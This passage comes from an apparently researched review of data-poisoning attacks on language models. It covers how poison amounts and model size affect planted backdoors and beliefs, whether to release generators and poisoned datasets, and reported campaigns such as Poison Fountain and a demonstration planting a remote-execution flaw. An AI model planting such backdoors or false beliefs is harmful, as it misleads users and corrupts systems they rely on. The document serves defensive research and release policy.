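Success rises with size in the Qwen families, though not at every step. The Llama and Gemma-2 differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, Gemma-2 is the one family in which Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned less from poisoned data. They suggest this might be because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or because the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually vulnerable. *Phantom Transfer* reports a rise with size in the newer Gemma 3 family. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the generator, more of the paper's 30 chosen public figures became favourites of the target with 27 billion parameters than of the targets with 12 or 4 billion.

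Larger models are probably more vulnerable to poisoning during fine-tuning, but differences between model families can hide this effect. The same differences would make it hard to compare two generators if a researcher tested one on a Llama target and the other on a Qwen target.

### The amount of poison

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. *Phantom Transfer* found the reverse, with 2,000 poisoned replies among 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The results may differ because the planted behaviours were different. A backdoor depends on a rare trigger, and clean documents contain nothing that contradicts it. A general preference has no trigger, so every clean reply may move the model back towards its usual opinions. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that researchers comparing how well generators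 plant a belief should keep both the number and the share of poisoned documents the same.

Adding more poisoned examples usually raises an attack's success rate, but not in every run. Sun and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 for one model on a story-writing task. The success rate rose in seven of eight configurations, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%, and fell in the other from 19.6% to 9.0%. They attribute the fall to the particular examples drawn.

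*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* addresses a different question, how much poison harms a model's performance on clean text. It defines the damage as the relative rise in perplexity and finds that it roughly follows a power law:

damage = perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ C × (poison rate)^a

In the paper's pretraining experiments, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. A simple argument predicts instead that a should be 2. A fully trained clean model is at a point of minimum error. A little poison moves it away from that point by a distance proportional to the poison rate, and near a smooth minimum, error grows with the square of the distance. Halving the poison rate would then cut the damage to a quarter.

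The proposed explanation is that a model learns much of what it knows from rare, extreme examples. Limiting their influence during training keeps out some poison but loses genuine information, and the best compromise depends on the poison rate. The paper works this out exactly for a form of linear regression, where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The damage scales with the poison rate raised to a power, which is q ÷ (q + 2) when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and 2 − 2 ÷ q when data is far more plentiful. With q = 4, these powers are 0.67 and 1.5, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage by 37% or 65%. The extension to language models is a hypothesis.

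In the pretraining experiments, both C and a grew with model size, so how models of different sizes compare depends on the poison rate. Suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.5, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 0.8. At a poison rate of 10%, perplexity rises by 32% for both. At 1%, it rises by 10% for the small model and 5% for the large one. At 20%, it rises more for the large model.

None of these numbers is an attack success rate. The experiments used gibberish and translated text as poison, at higher rates than most attacks assume, and the theory describes average damage rather than a planted behaviour. A model can learn a planted behaviour with little average damage. Sun and colleagues' models repeated a planted word in most of their poems, but their benchmark scores barely changed. The theory therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that a fixed number of documents can plant a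 backdoor, and its exponents can't predict how many documents about a noon bridge a target model would need.

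## Whether to release generators, prompts and poisoned datasets

A team that has measured a poisoning attack can decide separately whether to publish the finding, the code that tests target models, the code that runs the generator, the prompts, the documents and the trained models. Some of these help defenders far more than attackers, and for others the difference is much smaller.

### What each item gives away

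Suppose a team has used a small open model to make a target model output the claim that the Harrow Quay bridge turns once a day, at noon.

| Item | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding, such as how many documents the attack took | A reason to act and a standard for defences to meet | Encouragement, and an idea of how much text to write |
| Evaluation code | A way to repeat the measurements on other models | A way to rehearse an attack |
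| Generation code | Fresh samples on demand, and a chance to find mistakes in the pipeline | A working pipeline for any claim |
| Prompts | An explanation of why the documents read as they do | Wording that someone has already tested |
| Poisoned documents | Samples for testing filters, and exact text to search for in a corpus | Ready-made text for one claim |
| Poisoned models | Known cases for testing backdoor detectors | A model to pass off as clean |

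The noon bridge claim is harmless, so the documents and the trained model are safe to publish. Using a harmless claim doesn't make the generation code safe to publish, because anyone could replace the claim with a false one about a medicine and run the code again.

The table leaves out the generator because anyone can already download an ordinary open-weight model, and withholding its name would only make the study harder to check. This reasoning does not apply to a generator that the team has modified, for example by fine-tuning it to keep false facts consistent or altering it so that it rarely refuses.

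Even without an attacker, poisoned documents posted on an ordinary web page may also end up in someone's training data if a crawler collects them. Labeling them as false is not enough protection, since the target models in *Believe It or Not* learned plausible claims from documents with such a label. A password-protected archive would keep most crawlers out, and a unique marker in every document would let developers filter out any documents that crawlers still collected.

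### The case for publishing the pipeline

The argument for releasing everything rests on three premises:

1. Defenders need realistic samples.
2. Other researchers must be able to check the results.
3. Attackers could build the pipeline anyway.

Researchers do need samples to develop defences, but which samples they need depends on the defence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research on the properties of backdoors in open-weight models as groundwork for a practical scanner. To test such a scanner, its makers need models they know are backdoored, but they don't need the generator that produced the training documents.

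People who build document filters have more use for generated text, though a single released corpus could mislead them. Kumar and Sahaym's version of the RAGuard filter missed most poisoned passages once the familiar opening question was removed, and a filter tuned to one team's documents could fail in the same way. Generation code is more useful to defenders than a fixed corpus because they can vary the output, but they could also write new prompts about invented towns using only the published description of the method. To help settle whether defenders need the released material, researchers could build one filter with the released documents and another with home-made ones, then test both on text from generators that neither set came from. If the released documents gave no clear advantage, defenders' needs would be a poor reason to publish them.

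Releasing the saved documents and evaluation code makes results much easier to check, since a second team can train on the same text and see whether the target model changes in the same way. But some mistakes are in the generation code. Wang, Griffin and colleagues at first overstated the value of revising drafts because a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the drafts. Another team with the same documents and tests would have reproduced the misleading result. The best reply to this argument for releasing the generation code is that a few invited reviewers could inspect it privately. Whether that is enough depends on how often other readers find errors that invited reviewers miss, which nobody appears to have measured for poisoning research.

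The claim that attackers could build the pipeline anyway is strongest for belief manipulation. The main recipe is public, suitable generators are free, and even text from a hosted model is cheap, so a team that withholds its pipeline withholds only working code and tested prompts. To measure how much these help, researchers could give two groups of programmers the same paper, give one group the code as well, and ask both to plant the noon bridge in a small target model. If the code saved only an afternoon, withholding it would achieve little. If most of the group without the code failed, many attackers could not in practice build the pipeline themselves.

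When Anthropic published the 250-document result, it acknowledged that the news might encourage attacks, but called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. On this view, publicity helps defenders because they can still respond. Anthropic also judged the finding less useful to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting text into a training set, and they then have to design attacks that survive post-training and any targeted defences.

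This appears to conflict with the same article's statement that needing so few documents makes the vulnerability "far more accessible". The two are compatible if the finding mostly helps people who already control some training text. The argument from the order of moves also depends on defenders finding something when they look. The curation pipelines described earlier checked how documents looked, not whether they were true, so a defender could inspect a corpus and still miss well-written falsehoods.

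Anthropic's reasoning about release applies to a finding and a simple recipe that needs no generator. The reasoning would be weaker for a prose generator, because an attacker could use one to write many drafts, run them through publicly available filters, and use only those that passed.

### The case for holding back

The main reason for caution is that skill and time still limit many would-be attackers. No study described here has tested this for poisoning, but the spread of uncensored models is a comparable case. Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required working knowledge of its internals or of fine-tuning. Then a developer published a tool that reduced the job to one command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's new uncensored models. The number of people or groups making uncensored models rose from roughly 640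 to more than 1,055 by early March 2026. Of those who used the tool, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% for fine-tuning methods.

The tool doesn't account for all of the growth. If 132 models were 55.5% of November's total, about 106 were made with other methods, which is more than the earlier average of 89 a month. New applications that use uncensored models also began to multiply in mid-2025, before the tool existed, when software for running the models became more convenient. Still, both trends suggest that people use a technique more once it is easy, which is a reason to hesitate before publishing a polished pipeline.

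The comparison is limited in an important way, because someone who removes a model's refusals needs only a copy of the model, whereas someone who poisons a corpus has to get text into another organisation's training data. A generator can't supply that access, as Anthropic argues, but it could help an attacker whose access is unreliable. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 4% of short passages on eligible web pages survive extraction and filtering, so getting 250 passages into a corpus would take roughly 6,300 attempts. Site moderators would easily notice thousands of identical passages, and thousands of different ones are tedious for a person to write. How much a generator helps therefore depends on whether writing or posting the passages is harder. A simulation like Graf and colleagues' could estimate this without using live sites.

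Another reason for caution is that a release can't be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it has no control over the copies. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times. One account that had uploaded 936 compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but this doesn't affect copies under other accounts or on other sites.

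The best reply is that irreversibility bears on the order in which a team releases its materials. A team can publish its finding and evaluation code now and its generation code next year, but it can't withdraw the generation code once it is public. Defenders can't use the withheld material in the meantime. The delay is worthwhile if teams that release in stages often learn something during the wait that changes their decision, but if they never do, it mainly holds up defenders.

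The remaining objection is that an open generator has no provider who can monitor requests or close accounts. Casper and colleagues add that users can easily switch off any separate safety filter supplied with an open model. How much protection is lost depends on the text being generated. A hosted provider will probably notice repeated requests for dangerous instructions, but a request for council minutes about a bridge looks innocent whether or not the bridge is real. Hu and colleagues obtained up to 100 million tokens from a hosted model, much of it ordinary technical prose. The lack of a provider therefore matters most for openly harmful documents, and anyone who wants a model to write those can already choose from thousands of uncensored ones. A newly modified generator adds to the danger only if it writes better poisoned documents than the models already available. Its makers can check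 this before release by comparing it with an existing model on the same harmless task.

These arguments support different decisions for different items. There is a good case for publishing findings, evaluation code, and harmless documents and models, and Casper and colleagues also want more openness about methods and evaluations as well as parameters. Publishing overtly harmful documents is much harder to justify. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model to misbehave may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that no one knows how far the difficulty of obtaining training data holds attackers back. If it does, a public collection of harmful examples would remove that obstacle. Whether to release generation code is the closest call, and there is no evidence on how much time and skill it saves.

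### What teams said they would release

Zhang and colleagues announced one of the fullest releases. They planned to publish scripts for all four of their attacks, instructions for repeating every stage of training, and 105 model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. The total comes from

7 poisoning settings × 5 model sizes × 3 stages of training = 105 checkpoints.

The paper's experiments include four attacks at a poison rate of 0.1% and three lower rates for the gibberish attack, which already makes seven settings. If the total of seven refers to these settings, it doesn't include the clean models that detector developers would need to measure false alarms.

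Zhang and colleagues wrote that they might publish checksums of the poisoned datasets instead of the files, because the datasets were large. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes it. Publishing only checksums would not have kept the text private, since the scripts were meant to let anyone produce an exact copy and confirm it with the checksum.

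That works well for text that a program assembles from a fixed random seed, but not for the belief attack, because a script can't make GPT-4o write the same dialogues again. To make that dataset reproducible, the team would have to include the saved dialogues, which are short enough to share easily. A small open generator would be easier to rerun, but it might not reproduce every word, and one changed word would make the checksum fail. Teams that write documents with any language model should therefore save the text, even if they share it only with selected researchers.

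The team seems to have gone ahead with at least part of the release. According to a search listing, its official repository holds code and data, and the owners archived it on 1 February 2026. Archiving usually makes a repository read-only without removing it. The listing doesn't make clear whether the 105 checkpoints were ever released.

The paper's impact statement acknowledges that others could misuse the research, but argues that people have to identify vulnerabilities before they can fix them. That is a good reason to publish the finding, but it doesn't explain why the attack scripts and the models trained to comply with harmful requests should be public too. The added risk of releasing them is probably small, because the harmful-request attack failed and the models were weak. Releasing a more capable poisoned model would need more thought, since people who repackage it may drop its warning,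 and others might then build on the copy without knowing it was poisoned.

Other teams have released generated text, as Tice and colleagues did, or models trained on harmless poison, such as Apertus and Gaperon. Zhang and colleagues recommend releasing such models, an idea they credit to earlier work. They suggest that developers include benign backdoors at several poison rates in large pretraining runs, then check which ones survive the whole training process. The models can also serve as a benchmark for backdoor detectors. Releasing such models gives defenders realistic test cases without giving attackers a general-purpose generator, although a detector that finds a harmless language switch may still miss a harmful behaviour.

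### Real attempts to poison models

News reports about poisoning often don't distinguish what people intend from what they achieve. Someone who wants to corrupt a model may not get any text into its training data, and text that does get in may not change the model noticeably. To show that the text changed the model, researchers need to compare that model with one trained without the text.

The Poison Fountain campaign began in January 2026. According to Futurism, its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says the campaign wants to damage it. The campaign asks website owners to help pass poisoned data to the crawlers that collect training text. A member told The Register that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Red Hot Cyber, relying on The Register, reports that five people are involved.

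Its exposure and effect are much less clear. Futurism wrote that it was not yet known how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the material. It reported no change in any model and did not identify who or what had written the code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' tests of a public service of this kind show that faulty code can get through rebuilt curation pipelines about as often as ordinary code. This is evidence about exposure, but it doesn't establish that a model trained on the surviving code would write worse programs.

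Poison Fountain is also the best available evidence on whether publishing a finding encourages attempts. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes The Register's account that Anthropic's work, published the previous October, inspired the campaign. Anthropic had warned that publishing could encourage such attempts, and the campaign appeared about three months after the work was published.

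However, the campaign doesn't appear to use the attack that Anthropic described. The 250 documents planted a backdoor that only a trigger could activate, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* relates that kind of damage to the poisoned share of the corpus, so 250 faulty programs among billions of documents might have no measurable effect. The finding seems to have encouraged the organisers rather than given them a method, and withholding code or documents would probably not have stopped them. It has also helped the case for defence. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites it in calling for independent auditing and better records of where models and their training data come from.

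Other campaigners do want to use generators. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to flood the internet with misleading AI-written text. According to the article, companies' filtering should make commercial models considerably harder to poison, and the greater concern is specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which may learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The evidence only partly supports the claim about filtering, because filters reduce an attacker's chances but don't single out false documents.

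In some cases, false text has clearly changed what AI systems told users. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses data poisoning and tries to get AI systems to repeat misinformation. Groups like this once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

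The hot-dog result probably didn't come from training, despite Schneier's title. Developers don't normally collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day, but a chatbot can find a new page through a search and summarise it immediately. The DuckDuckGo error also appeared in a search summary, so it probably came from retrieved text as well. These incidents resemble the retrieval attacks that Zou and colleagues studied, and they are poor evidence that anyone has changed a model's parameters. The journalist wrote the hot-dog page personally, and AdNews describes posts that imitate first-person human stories but doesn't attribute them to a language model.

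The same caution applies to propaganda sites that governments or their supporters run in the hope that chatbots will repeat their content. A chatbot that cites such a site probably found it through search. To show that the site had influenced training, researchers would have to turn off search and compare the chatbot's answers with those of a similar model never trained on the site.

A demonstration in July 2026 did change a model's parameters. Digital Trends reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise. The work took about an hour and cost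 less than $100.

Paxton-Fear used ten examples, as Sun and colleagues did in their main experiments. But she controlled the fine-tuning, so her demonstration doesn't show that she could have planted the same flaw through text on the web. Digital Trends doesn't identify who or what wrote the examples, but this hardly matters for the debate about release, because a competent programmer could write ten by hand.

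Semgrep says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. The statement is more credible because the company sells security products and has an interest in taking the threat seriously. Semgrep also argues that no one can reliably detect such tampering, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

### Licences, hosting rules and restricted access

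The licence is the main legal limit on the use of an open-weight model. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 place few restrictions on what people generate, while other licences forbid particular uses or set conditions on training further models with the output. Hosted services have their own terms. A team that wants to publish its documents has to check the terms of every model used to write them, which means checking six models for a corpus like Tice and colleagues'.

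Licences are hard to enforce once a model has spread. Casper and colleagues review two ways of tracing a model. Developers can put a watermark in its parameters, but compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model may make the mark undetectable. Researchers can also compare the parameters of two models to see whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Both methods start from a suspicious model, so they would not help someone who has found a suspicious document and wants to know which model generated it.

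Hugging Face and similar platforms can remove models that break their content policies, but Casper and colleagues note that they struggle to identify such models reliably. A generator tuned to write poisoned documents would be especially difficult to recognise, because its distinguishing skill might be keeping invented facts consistent across thousands of articles, which is also useful to novelists and game designers.

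Conferences have some influence over what researchers publish. Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with a reproducibility statement listing the files the team planned to release and an impact statement defending the research as a whole. Reviewers could ask for something more specific, such as a sentence on why each file needs to be public. Such a request would still come late for many papers, including this one, which had circulated in an earlier version the year before.

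Staged access offers a compromise between full release and secrecy. A developer lets a small group use a model, watches for unexpected uses, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Casper and colleagues describe several technical ways to do this, but most of them suit a small generator badly:

- Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. A generator with 7 billion is on the order of a hundred times larger.
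- Hardware locking ties a model to approved machines, which would exclude many of the researchers who chose a small model because it runs on equipment they already own.
- Split deployment keeps some of the model's layers on the developer's server. In the small models that researchers have tested, attackers could easily reconstruct the missing part.

Split deployment would also be slow, because the two halves have to communicate for every token. A corpus of 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each contains 20 million tokens. At a twentieth of a second per exchange, generating the documents one at a time would take more than 11 days. Generating 32 at once would take about nine hours, if the connection could handle the traffic.

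The simplest option is to approve people individually and send them the files. This prevents casual misuse, but nothing technical stops an approved user from passing on a copy. Individual approval also lets the original team decide who may check its work. Applicants from well-known institutions will probably be approved more easily than independent researchers, and a team may be slow to help someone who expects to refute its work. An independent body could decide instead, though someone would have to pay for it.

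Alternatively, the team could run the generator as a service that takes a universe context from outsiders and returns documents. The team could then monitor requests and cut off misuse, but users would lose privacy and permanence, the main advantages of a small open model. They would give up too much for little added safety in a study of the noon bridge, though the restriction may be reasonable for a generator that writes openly harmful text.

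Few open-weight developers report using staged access. Casper and colleagues examined the technical documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. None of it mentioned staged deployment or ways of tracing copies, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported testing how users might tamper with the model. Developers may take steps they don't document, but outsiders can't rely on that.

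The rules can also burden defenders more than attackers. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a safe harbour (a promise not to penalise good-faith safety research), and that some even hinder such research with legal or technical obstacles. A university researcher who alters a generator to study harmful poisoned documents may therefore need legal advice first, while an attacker can download the same model and ignore the licence.
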